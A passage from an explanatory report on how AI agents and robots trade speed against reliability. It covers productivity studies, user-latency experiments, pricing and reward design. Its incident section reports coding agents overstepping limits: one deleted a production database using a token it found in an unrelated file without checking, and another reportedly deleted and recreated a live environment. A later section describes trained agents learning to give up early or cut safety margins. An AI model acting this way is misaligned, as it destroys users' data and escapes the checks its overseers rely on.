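This assumes that the danger stays where it is, but a robot may also be moving towards the person. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the version for robots, which adds the distance the robot covers while it reacts and brakes. At 1.5 metres per second, our arm covers 300 mm before it starts to brake and 225 mm while braking, for a total of 2,275 mm. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second, it can stop in 0.1 seconds, and the required distance falls to 1,555 mm. The person can then come 720 mm closer before the robot has to stop.

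The same formula shows why a large model shouldn't control the emergency stop. Claude Sonnet 5 took 5.2 seconds to respond on the simulated streets. If a robot had to wait that long before it began to brake, a person could walk more than 8 metres in that time. With Grok, which took 38 seconds, the person could walk about 61 metres. A separate sensor and a simple, fast controller can keep the distance short however long the model takes to respond.

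Where people and robots need to touch or work within reach of each other, the speed limit depends on impact force instead. If the person's body gives way like a spring, the peak force is proportional to the robot's speed, so halving the speed halves the force. The force also rises with the robot's moving mass, but less than proportionally, so a light arm can move faster than a heavy one under the same force limit. The tool's shape also matters, because a sharp edge concentrates the force on a small area.

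A robot that limits force has to stay slow whenever contact is possible, even if nobody is there. One that monitors its distance from people can run at full speed in an empty area, but it loses time by slowing down whenever someone approaches or walks past.

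## Speed and quality in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers controlled how the agents worked. Outside the laboratory, teams decide when to adopt an agent and what to use it for, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Researchers also tend to measure the speed of a whole project, such as how much code a team adds each month, instead of how long an agent takes to finish a task.

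### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed long-term evidence on AI code editors comes from a study of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor in 2024 and 2025.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each project's output after it adopted Cursor with the change in similar projects that didn't adopt it. This accounts for the possibility that adopters may have been busier to begin with or might have sped up anyway. Suppose a project adds 10,000 lines of code a month before adopting Cursor and 15,000 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 8,000 to 9,600. Output from the similar projects grew by 20%, so the adopter would probably have reached 12,000 lines without Cursor.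 The estimated effect is the difference between 12,000 and 15,000 lines, an increase of 25%.

The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate if nobody had adopted Cursor, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers matched each adopter with up to three projects that used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity, and they checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. But if a team adopts Cursor because it is about to start a big push, the estimated effect of Cursor will still include the extra work.

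Projects that adopted Cursor added an average of 28.6% more code than expected, though the true figure could be from about 4% to 58%. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but hardly changed overall. At the peak, projects added nearly four times as much code as expected. After two months, there was no significant gain.

The decline in quality lasted longer. Warnings from static-analysis tools, which scan code for likely bugs and bad practice without running it, rose by 30.3%. Cognitive complexity, a score that increases with branching and nesting, rose by 41.6%. Both remained high over the six months that the researchers tracked after adoption.

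The warning and complexity figures are totals for each project, so adding more code of the usual quality would raise them too. When a second analysis accounted for project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects. (The paper's discussion section gives 25%, which doesn't match its latest table of results.) Most of the extra warnings therefore came from having more code, while some of the extra complexity came from how Cursor's users wrote it.

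### How complexity slows later work

Complicated code slows later work because any person or agent who changes it has to trace more paths through it and can break more things. The paper estimates the size of this effect by using each project's complexity in one month to predict how much code is added the next. Its latest coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity cuts the code added the following month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings cuts it by about a third. The text gives larger reductions, 64.5% and 50.3%, but they don't match those coefficients.

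A 41.6% rise in complexity would therefore reduce later output by about 22%. This doesn't fully explain why the gain disappeared, since complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's initial boost. The researchers suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Output did stay higher where developers were still editing Cursor's settings files, but they may have kept using it because it was already working well for them.

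Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. A developer who replaces 200 confusing lines with 50 clear ones has improved the project, but by this measure has done little work.

### Autonomous agents and written instructions

Newer agents can write a whole feature and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept or reject. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to 518 projects that began receiving agents' pull requests, mostly in mid-2025. In 401 of them, the agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace. The other 117 had already used an AI code editor.

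Denisov-Blanch and colleagues later reanalysed these projects, comparing those that stored written instructions for agents alongside their code with those that did not. Such instructions might tell the agent to run a code checker before it calls a change finished. The table compares the results of all three studies. Figures in brackets are uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
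|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | (+3%) | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agent was the first AI tool | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agent came after an AI editor | (+3%) | (−6%) | (+19%) | +43% |
| Agent first, no written instructions | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| Agent first, written instructions | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% |

Agarwal and colleagues report a loss of quality, with about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity on average across their two groups of projects. Complexity rose in both groups, but only the projects new to AI clearly got faster. In the months after adoption, those projects were still adding between 49% and 109% more code than expected, while projects that already had an AI editor got only a short boost. The researchers suggest that the projects with an AI editor, which were larger and busier, had already made the easy gains and needed more time to review and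 merge what the agents wrote.

The lasting gain in the first group may partly reflect which projects the researchers included. Projects needed at least 10 pull requests from agents, which excluded teams that tried an agent and soon gave up. By contrast, the Cursor study included any project that had saved a Cursor settings file. The result for the second group is imprecise, because the true change in lines added could be anywhere from a fall of 35% to a rise of 36%. Complexity in that group was already unusually high two months before the projects adopted their first agent, so the agent can't have caused all of the increase.

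Written instructions seem to halve the rise in complexity, but the evidence is weak. Even if instructions made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Teams that write instructions may also review code more strictly or use better models. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with instructions had added them before the month they adopted an agent. Some projects may have added them because quality was already falling, which would make instructions look less useful than they are. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

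If instructions do help, they improve quality with little effort from developers. In a separate set of company projects, teams never changed 73.8% of instruction files after adding them, so writing them was mostly a one-time effort. The agent does spend some time on every task running the checks specified in the files.

### Defects that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual defects instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits attributed in project records to one of five AI coding tools. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue was still present in the project's latest version.

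The commits introduced 484,366 issues, but 91% of commits introduced none. Of the issues, 89.3% were maintenance problems such as unused variables, 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still there at the end. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Projects may fix most issues early and leave the rest indefinitely, since steady fixing should leave a smaller share of the older ones. However, the older and newer issues came from different mixes of projects and tools. In one project, a bug that would crash part of the program took 42 days to fix. In another, a network request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever, has been in the code since December 2024.

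The AI tools' commits removed slightly more maintenance problems than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they removed. Liu and colleagues had no comparable set of commits written only by people, so their results don't show that AI code is worse than human code. A manual check of 99 issues from the automatic analysis found that about 14% were false alarms and about 15% had the wrong label for whether they remained in the code.

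More than 80% of the errors that could make a program fail were references to variables or functions that didn't exist. An ordinary code checker can flag these in seconds, so skipping that check saves almost no time.

These studies support the claim that adopting AI tools made code more complex, at least in open-source projects. Because none of them recorded how long the agents worked, how much they reasoned or which checks they ran, they don't show whether a slower setting on the same agent would have produced better code.

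### Faster coding without a faster project

METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI tools saved experienced programmers time. The 16 participants listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI, typically Cursor with the models of the time. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the project studies, because neither the developer nor the task's difficulty determined when AI was available.

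In one study, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work. An agent that writes code in minutes can still slow a developer down if writing the request, waiting for the answer, and checking and correcting the code take longer than doing the work by hand.

That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The range around each estimate extends to a 9% slowdown.

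METR considers even these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

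More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In a July note, METR (2026) distinguished an eightfold rise in code output among contributors at Anthropic from an eightfold rise in productivity, because people reallocate their time when code becomes easier to write. The earlier formula for faster serving gives another reason. If writing code takes up 40% of a project's time and agents make it eight times as fast, the whole project runs only about 1.5 times as fast. Review, testing and deciding what to build then take up most of the project's time.

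### Robots at customer sites

Most available figures on robots in commercial use come from the companies that sell the robots. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026), which develops general-purpose robot models, published results from two partners. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. In both cases, people watch remotely and step in when a robot gets stuck.

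Weave reports that adding its own data to the model's initial training cut repeated missed grasps per load of laundry by 42% and halved the number of interventions. Ultra reports a higher success rate with a newer model, and higher throughput when that model's training included Ultra's data. One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If autonomy is measured as a share of working time, as in Weave's results, people took over for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

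By these accounts, speed and reliability improved together. This is plausible because a robot that misses fewer grasps spends less time retrying. But the companies compared different models and training data, not the same robot at different speeds, so their results don't show how moving faster would affect a robot's reliability.

Physical Intelligence and its partners also chose which results to publish, and one good shift may not be typical. Human help can hide failures from customers. If a person fixes a badly packed box before it leaves the warehouse, the order arrives as it should even though the robot failed.

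### Three incidents with coding agents

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its login details didn't match. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a report in the AI Incident Database, describes how the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume without asking for help first. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour crisis.

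Excessive permissions were clearly part of the cause. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway hosted the database, and its explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to that interface.

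A skipped check probably contributed too. According to Particle News, the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying what it was deleting. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but this one evidently deleted the wrong volume without finding out what was on it. These accounts don't show that haste played a part, because the nine seconds are how long the deletion itself took, and it would have taken the same time if the agent had checked first.

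Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course site DataTalks.Club, skipped a check while supervising an agent in early 2026. He was using Claude Code to move another website onto DataTalks.Club's cloud infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had advised against sharing the infrastructure, but Grigorev didn't think a separate setup was worth the trouble and expense. The work used Terraform, a program that lists the changes it will make to a company's servers before carrying them out. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes letting the agent run both steps instead of reading the list first.

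Terraform then destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course records. Grigorev eventually restored the database. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent also had permission to destroy the live system. Reading the list would probably have revealed the problem in a few minutes, so this case comes closest to showing that saving time caused the damage. But nobody has shown that the agent itself was hurrying or that a slower model would have noticed the mistake.

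The cause of an Amazon outage in December 2025 is in dispute. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times cited four unnamed people in reporting a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, resolve a problem without intervention. The agent reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions.

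Amazon accepts that permissions were the cause. But a badly configured role only makes a harmful action possible, so Amazon's explanation doesn't settle whether the agent also made a bad decision. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that a missing check also contributed, but neither side has shown that haste was a factor.

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

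*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 events that became public between 2022 and 2026. It separates real harm, such as Replit's deletion of a customer's database, from demonstrations that harm was possible. In one demonstration, researchers used a specially written email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no known harm to any customer. Counting demonstrations as real harm would exaggerate the damage so far.

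Even a list of real incidents doesn't show how often agents fail, because people report a wiped database but few report a mistake they fixed in a minute. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines 547 incidents with coding agents, of which 31.1% involved data loss and nearly 60% were of high or critical severity. Those percentages apply to the reported incidents, not to all runs or all failures. The same reporting bias affects *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which found that 40% of the file-damage reports with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover.

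Calculating an incident rate also requires the number of runs, which these collections don't include. The 150 incidents that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* classifies as critical would amount to one in 10,000 runs if there were 1.5 million runs, and one in 10 million if there were 1.5 billion. Unreported incidents would raise the rate by an unknown amount.

Comparing incidents with one another doesn't reveal their causes either. Suppose that nobody confirmed the agent's actions in 95% of all runs, and that 75% of incidents happened in those runs. The 75% figure wouldn't show that skipping confirmation is dangerous, because incidents would be more than six times as common in runs with confirmation. The likely explanation would be that people ask for confirmation mainly when the work is risky.

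Slow runs can also do damage. In one of the 547 incidents, an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session. To find out whether haste makes such losses more likely, researchers would need logs of both harmful and harmless runs. Each log would need to include the effort setting, permissions, checks and type of task.

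## What users and deployers want

The stopping rule requires a value for each minute of delay, and that value depends on who is waiting. Researchers have asked companies how long their agents may take and measured how delay changes people's ratings, votes and behavior. Prices roughly indicate what people will pay to wait less.

### Companies that can wait

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams building agents for real use and surveyed 306 practitioners from April to November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 53 who said how long a response could take, 66% could accept minutes or longer. Seventeen percent hadn't set a limit, and if the 66% includes them, only about half of the 53 had decided that minutes were acceptable.

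The interviews suggest that so many teams can wait because most of their agents do background work that would take a person much longer, such as preparing insurance approval requests or sorting through software incidents. Teams said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague, especially when they are short of staff. Some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only 5 of the 20 cases needed real-time responses. Two of those were voice agents, whose developers named delay as their hardest problem.

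Reliability was the top challenge overall. In the survey, 38% gave first priority to "core technical performance", which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Many teams deal with unreliable agents by limiting their autonomy. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some teams give agents read-only access, and others require a person to approve important steps. Waiting for a person takes time, so these teams already give up some speed for reliability, although a few also limit steps to keep the agent quick.

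Pan and colleagues conclude that relaxed time limits let most teams put quality first. That is plausible, but a team that tolerates a five-minute wait may still prefer one minute, and the survey doesn't show how much extra reliability would justify a longer wait. It also covers only agents that made it into use, so any that users abandoned in early tests for being too slow wouldn't appear in the results.

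The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers found their first interview teams through professional contacts, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at agent-building events and on social media. Even if the sample were random, the 66% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 points, because it is based on 53 answers. Pan and colleagues advise against treating such figures as fixed rates. The answers are also at least a year old. Many teams were using Claude Opus 4.1 or o3, and people who have since used faster agents may have become less patient.

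### Instant answers lose votes

Researchers know much more about how people react to chatbot delays. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site's designers had expected fast answers to have an advantage.

In March 2026, the site began reusing answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to show the visitor a stored answer or a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, typically over 4.3 seconds. The designers added pauses so that stored answers would appear gradually too, but a software bug shortened the pauses, and a typical stored answer appeared in full in 0.3 seconds.

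When visitors picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one, they picked the stored answer 22% of the time. Among answers to the same question, instant display lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 17 to 34.

The stored answers weren't worse. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both formats, and the average text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Compared with its competitor, the same text was also 23 points less likely to be labeled "complete" by visitors when it appeared at once, and 7 points more likely to be labeled "incorrect".

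The two likely explanations are that people give credit for effort they can see, and that they find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. The study can't separate the two. Part of the penalty for instant display came from the contrast with a second answer that was still being written. When both answers were new, they got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 points lower for an instant answer shown beside a new one, but only 1.4 points lower when both answers appeared instantly. The penalty might therefore be smaller in an ordinary chatbot, which shows one answer at a time.

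The result comes from 1,005 votes, mostly on short, common questions, such as what the capital of France is. Ten questions accounted for 62% of the answers in the sample. Most visitors didn't vote. Instant display reduced the share of all conversations in the sample that an answer won from 11.2% to about 9.7%.

None of this shows that users want slower models, because the random draw changed how an answer appeared, not the work the model did.

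### Long waits end conversations

Chen and colleagues studied the effect of waiting itself by using the slowdowns that occur when model providers are busy. On a busy day, the same model takes longer to produce an answer of the same length, for reasons unrelated to the question. Slower answers didn't win more votes. The plausible effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, so any credit voters give for apparent deliberation must be small.

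Longer waits did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. In 324,029 conversations, about 23% of visitors asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Almost all of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Visitors were about equally likely to continue after typical waits between 10 and 40 seconds. Compared with the fastest group, the share who continued was 0.9 points lower when the typical wait was 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower when it was 111 seconds.

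The researchers then examined 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 to 2025. These users were talking to one model about their own concerns, without voting. They sent another message after 39% of replies. When a reply took nearly three times as long as usual, that share fell by 1 to 2 percentage points.

The WildChat result is weaker for newer models. When Chen and colleagues used only the delays caused by busy periods, they found a clear effect for GPT-3.5 but none for GPT-4 and later models. A follow-up question is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because some people stop asking once they have what they need.

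### Silence before an answer

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. They set the delay before the first word of every answer to 2, 9 or 20 seconds, after which the text always appeared at the same speed.

People who waited 2 seconds for answers rated their thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers as less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. The model was the same throughout, so a longer wait made its answers seem better without improving them. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14% suspected a technical problem and 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

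The length of the wait didn't change how many prompts people sent. But they were paid to finish three tasks, so they were less free to leave than someone using a chatbot at home. The ratings also don't contradict the votes on compar:IA, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the start of each answer, while a busy provider can slow the whole answer down.

In spoken conversation, people preferred the shortest wait. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters, including a hotel receptionist and a shop manager. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the wait was silent, people found characters that took 1.5 seconds more engaging and competent than those that took 6.5, and were more willing to talk to them again.

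At the end, 57% of participants chose one of the fastest characters as their favorite, and 61% chose one of the slowest as their least favorite. Having a character touch its chin and say "Hmm, let's see" made the longer pauses feel shorter, but didn't reliably improve the other ratings.

A pause of several seconds therefore seems to help in text chat but hurt in spoken conversation. People rarely wait that long for a reply when speaking, so they probably take the silence as a sign that something has gone wrong. In a chat window, the same pause can look as if the system is thinking. Both groups judged a system's quality partly by its timing, even though the delay was artificial.

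Both experiments tested single replies with waits of up to 20 seconds, which is a different kind of service from an agent that works for 20 minutes and returns a finished program. The system didn't use the extra time to avoid mistakes in either experiment, so the results don't show how much delay people would accept for better work.

### Waiting for an agent

People often wait no longer for a coding agent than for a chatbot. *SWE-chat*, a 2026 study of real coding sessions, found that half of Claude Code's turns finished within about 20 seconds and 90% within a minute and a half. Longer runs seem more common among experienced users. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one advanced user reported runs of 15 to 20 minutes, and another developer 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes.

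The heaviest users avoid waiting by running several agents at once. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of Codex use ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Typical users ran agents only sporadically. Someone with a dozen tasks in progress can ignore a slow one, so the patience of heavy users is weak evidence of how long a person with a single task and a deadline would wait.

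*SWE-chat* reports that users of Claude Code interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working, but asked for corrections after about 46%. Poor results may therefore bother them more often than long runs do. The comparison is rough, because people also interrupt an agent when they see it making a mistake, and they can ask for a correction only if they notice that something is wrong.

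Some people may use agents mainly to save effort. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants managed a website's content by hand, through an AI assistant, or both. Delegating reduced the number of interactions, but tasks took about as long. Participants also showed no sign of keeping the riskier operations for themselves. If people delegate deleting a page as readily as adding one, their choices are a poor guide to how carefully an agent should handle each.

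### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Cognition, which makes the coding agents Devin and Windsurf, argues in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) that a shorter wait isn't always much better for the user. If an agent responds within a few seconds, the user stays absorbed in the work, and if it takes a long time, the user can do something else. The worst waits are in between, in what the company calls the "Semi-Async Valley of Death".

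Cognition aims for responses within 5 seconds, a limit it admits is arbitrary. It estimates that the chance of breaking a user's concentration rises by 10% with every second. If this means that each second carries a 10% risk, the chance is 41% after 5 seconds and 88% after 20. The company says it has seen how people use its agents on a huge scale, but it published no data for the estimate. It was launching a fast code-search tool at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm from waiting. Cognition says other companies have the opposite incentive, because an agent that works alone for 30 hours makes headlines.

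For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work in case it made a mistake, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most found the agent's record of its reasoning hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, which could distract them for longer than they intended.

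The main difficulty was that nobody knew how long a run would take. One person said a run might take five seconds or an hour. The researchers tried using a language model to predict how long each run would take, but its estimates were too inaccurate to use.

They then tested a side panel called Sidecar, which lets people discuss the task with a second assistant while the agent works. The panel also points out decisions the agent has made without instructions. Sixteen people built small web tools or made short videos, with and without the panel. The typical wait was about 75 seconds either way, but people spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had the panel, down from 35% without it.

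People felt less distracted with Sidecar, although they found the work more mentally demanding. The panel helped some of them notice gaps in their instructions before they saw the finished result. Users can therefore improve reliability while they wait if they have something useful to check. But the study was small, all the participants worked at one large technology company, and the researchers were testing their own design.

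If medium-length waits really are the worst, then each extra minute of delay isn't equally bad, contrary to the assumption in the stopping rule. Cutting a run from 90 seconds to 45 might help the user very little, because both waits are too short for other work. Extending a run from 3 minutes to 10 might also do little harm if the agent sends a message when it finishes, and a developer could use the extra time for tests. But the longer run would be a mistake if the user needs the result before doing anything else.

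It is still unclear how long users can wait before the delay does harm. Visitors to compar:IA were no less likely to continue the conversation after waiting 40 seconds than after waiting 10, which is evidence against a sharp limit at 5 seconds. However, a person can lose concentration during the wait and still ask another question.

None of these 2026 studies measured how long people would wait for a more reliable agent. Researchers could test this by letting people choose between an agent that takes 3 minutes and succeeds 85% of the time and one that takes 12 minutes and succeeds 97% of the time. Participants would need to use their own tasks and fix the failures themselves, because people find it easy to choose the faster agent when someone else has to fix its mistakes.

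### What people pay for speed

Unlike Codex-Spark, Anthropic's fast mode doesn't use a smaller model. If quality stays the same, as Anthropic says, customers are paying only for a shorter wait.

Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 launched in February 2026. Willison recorded its price as $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $5 and $25. A launch discount halved the fast price for about the first nine days.

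Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, which takes 200 seconds. Anthropic's fast mode, at its maximum advertised speed of 2.5 times the normal rate, would take 80 seconds, saving two minutes. At the full launch price, the output cost an extra $1.25, or $37.50 per hour saved, slightly more than the average US hourly wage of $33.54 that Sun and colleagues used to value waiting time. The true price was higher because the text the agent read also cost six times as much, and coding agents read a lot.

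Prices have since fallen. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for fast mode on Opus 5.5, and $16 and $80 on its stronger model, Fable 5.2. A fast token from Opus 5.5 cost 1.6 times as much as a standard token from Opus 4.6 had in February. The premium over Opus 5.5's own standard price can't be more than the whole fast price, so in the example above, the extra charge for output would be at most 40 cents, or $12 per hour saved.

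Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, quick rounds of edits and urgent deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Anthropic sells the product, but its advice fits the theory that delays matter less when nobody is waiting, as well as what the deployers said about background work.

Prices for fast mode are weak evidence of what most users want, because without sales figures we don't know how many people pay them. Subscribers have to pay extra for fast mode, so some who hate waiting may still avoid it because of the bill, while others may have an employer who pays. A price cut could mean that few people bought fast mode at the old price, or that it became cheaper to provide.

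### Why votes and ratings are poor guides

Users notice a delay immediately, but they may discover a failure weeks later or not at all. In the earlier example of a fast agent and a slow one, the slow agent prevented 12 failures per 100 tasks and was the better choice if a failure took more than 33 minutes to fix. A user who noticed only a third of the failures would count 4 prevented, and would prefer the slow agent only if a failure took more than 100 minutes to fix.

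Ratings given right after a task therefore favor hasty agents. They would also miss the kind of harm found in the Cursor projects, where the extra complexity outlasted the extra speed. Asking users again a month later would reveal some of these problems, but only if users could trace them back to the agent.

Companies can also find reliability harder to measure than speed. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that teams often judge an agent by how much sooner the work is finished, which is easy to measure. Only 12% of those surveyed had deployed agents to reduce risk, a benefit that takes much longer to confirm. Coding teams can run tests to check for mistakes, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late.

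Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out other people the agent affects. Patients don't rate the agent their clinic uses, and neither do customers whose records a coding agent deletes or pedestrians who have to step around a delivery robot. A clinic might reasonably be pleased with an agent that saves its staff an hour a day, while its patients bear most of the harm from the agent's errors.

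Votes also may not reflect the harm from delay. When two slow models compete, one still wins, and the result doesn't show whether the visitor gave up afterwards. Follow-up questions reveal some of that harm, but not whether the answers were right.

Finally, people's judgments of an answer's quality depend partly on how and when it appears. Voters on compar:IA called the same words incorrect more often when they appeared at once, and laboratory participants found answers more thoughtful after an artificial delay. A company that trained or selected agents by such ratings could raise its scores by changing how the output appears, without preventing any failures. It would have to check the agent's work directly to learn whether extra time makes the agent more reliable.

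## Training agents to balance speed and reliability

Developers can also train an agent to balance speed and reliability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A designer who wants a faster agent can subtract a small amount from an attempt's reward for each step the agent takes. The size of that deduction determines how much reliability the agent learns to trade for speed.

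### How a reward puts a price on time

Suppose every step costs 1 and a failure costs a further *C*. Partway through a task, an agent expects to take *n* more steps and has a chance *p* of success. Continuing has an expected cost of *n* + (1 − *p*)*C*, while failing at once costs *C*. The agent should therefore continue only if

*n* < *pC*.

If *n* is 70, *p* is 60% and *C* is 100, the expected penalty is 110 for continuing and 100 for failing right away, so the agent does better by failing. It might do this by submitting an unfinished repair or dropping the object it is carrying. If *C* is 200, the expected penalty is 150 for continuing and 200 for failing, so the agent does better by continuing. An agent trained with too small a *C* therefore learns to fail quickly. With *C* at 100, it would learn to give up on any task that takes more than 100 steps, even one it was certain to complete.

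*C* also determines how many extra steps the agent will take to make success more likely, as the penalty for failure does in planning. With *C* at 10,000, the agent would take up to 100 extra steps to raise its chance of success by one percentage point.

Discounting also favors speed, though less obviously. It multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before the agent receives it. With a factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, succeeding after *n* steps is worth 0.99^n. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time then has about the same expected discounted reward as one that succeeds 97% of the time if it is about 13 steps faster, because 0.97 × 0.99^13 is about 0.85. The 13-step difference is the same whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000.

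Some robots receive 50 commands a second. If each command counted as a step, an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up 12 percentage points of success to save about a quarter of a second. With a factor of 0.9999, it would give up the same 12 points only if it saved about 1,300 steps, or 26 seconds. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for later harm. At 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives 500 steps after a mistake counts for less than 7 when the agent makes the mistake.

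### Passing too close to obstacles

A penalty for each step can also teach an agent to leave little margin for error. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach around two pillars it couldn't see. The pillars stayed in roughly the same places, so the arm could learn to avoid them by trial and error. Each step reduced the reward by 0.05, and each step inside a pillar reduced it by another 0.2. The arm learned to pass the pillars with an average of 9.6 mm to spare. When Hao added more penalties, including one for coming within 80 mm of a pillar, the arm kept 47.9 mm away and took a path about 19% longer.

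The two versions were about equally safe with pillars of the size used in training. The arm reached its goal without a collision in 92.5% of runs without the added penalties and 94.3% with them. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 35 mm, the success rate fell to 69.3% without the penalties but stayed at 94.3% with them. At 55 mm, the rates were 9.5% without the penalties and 89.4% with them. Testing only under training conditions would have shown little benefit from the longer path.

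Making the collision penalty 50 times as large barely helped. The arm kept an average of 17.3 mm away from the pillar and succeeded safely in 18.0% of runs with the largest pillars. The penalty applies only when the arm hits the pillar, so the best path is still the shortest one, which passes very close.

In preliminary runs, Hao ended each attempt at the first collision, and the arm without the added penalties eventually collided every time. It may have learned to fail quickly because a crash also ended the step costs.

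Avoiding some mistakes requires caution well before the danger appears. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated walking robot that must keep its body within a height limit. Once the robot has jumped too hard, nothing it does in the air can keep it under the limit, so it has to learn to hold back before it jumps.

### Robots that practise

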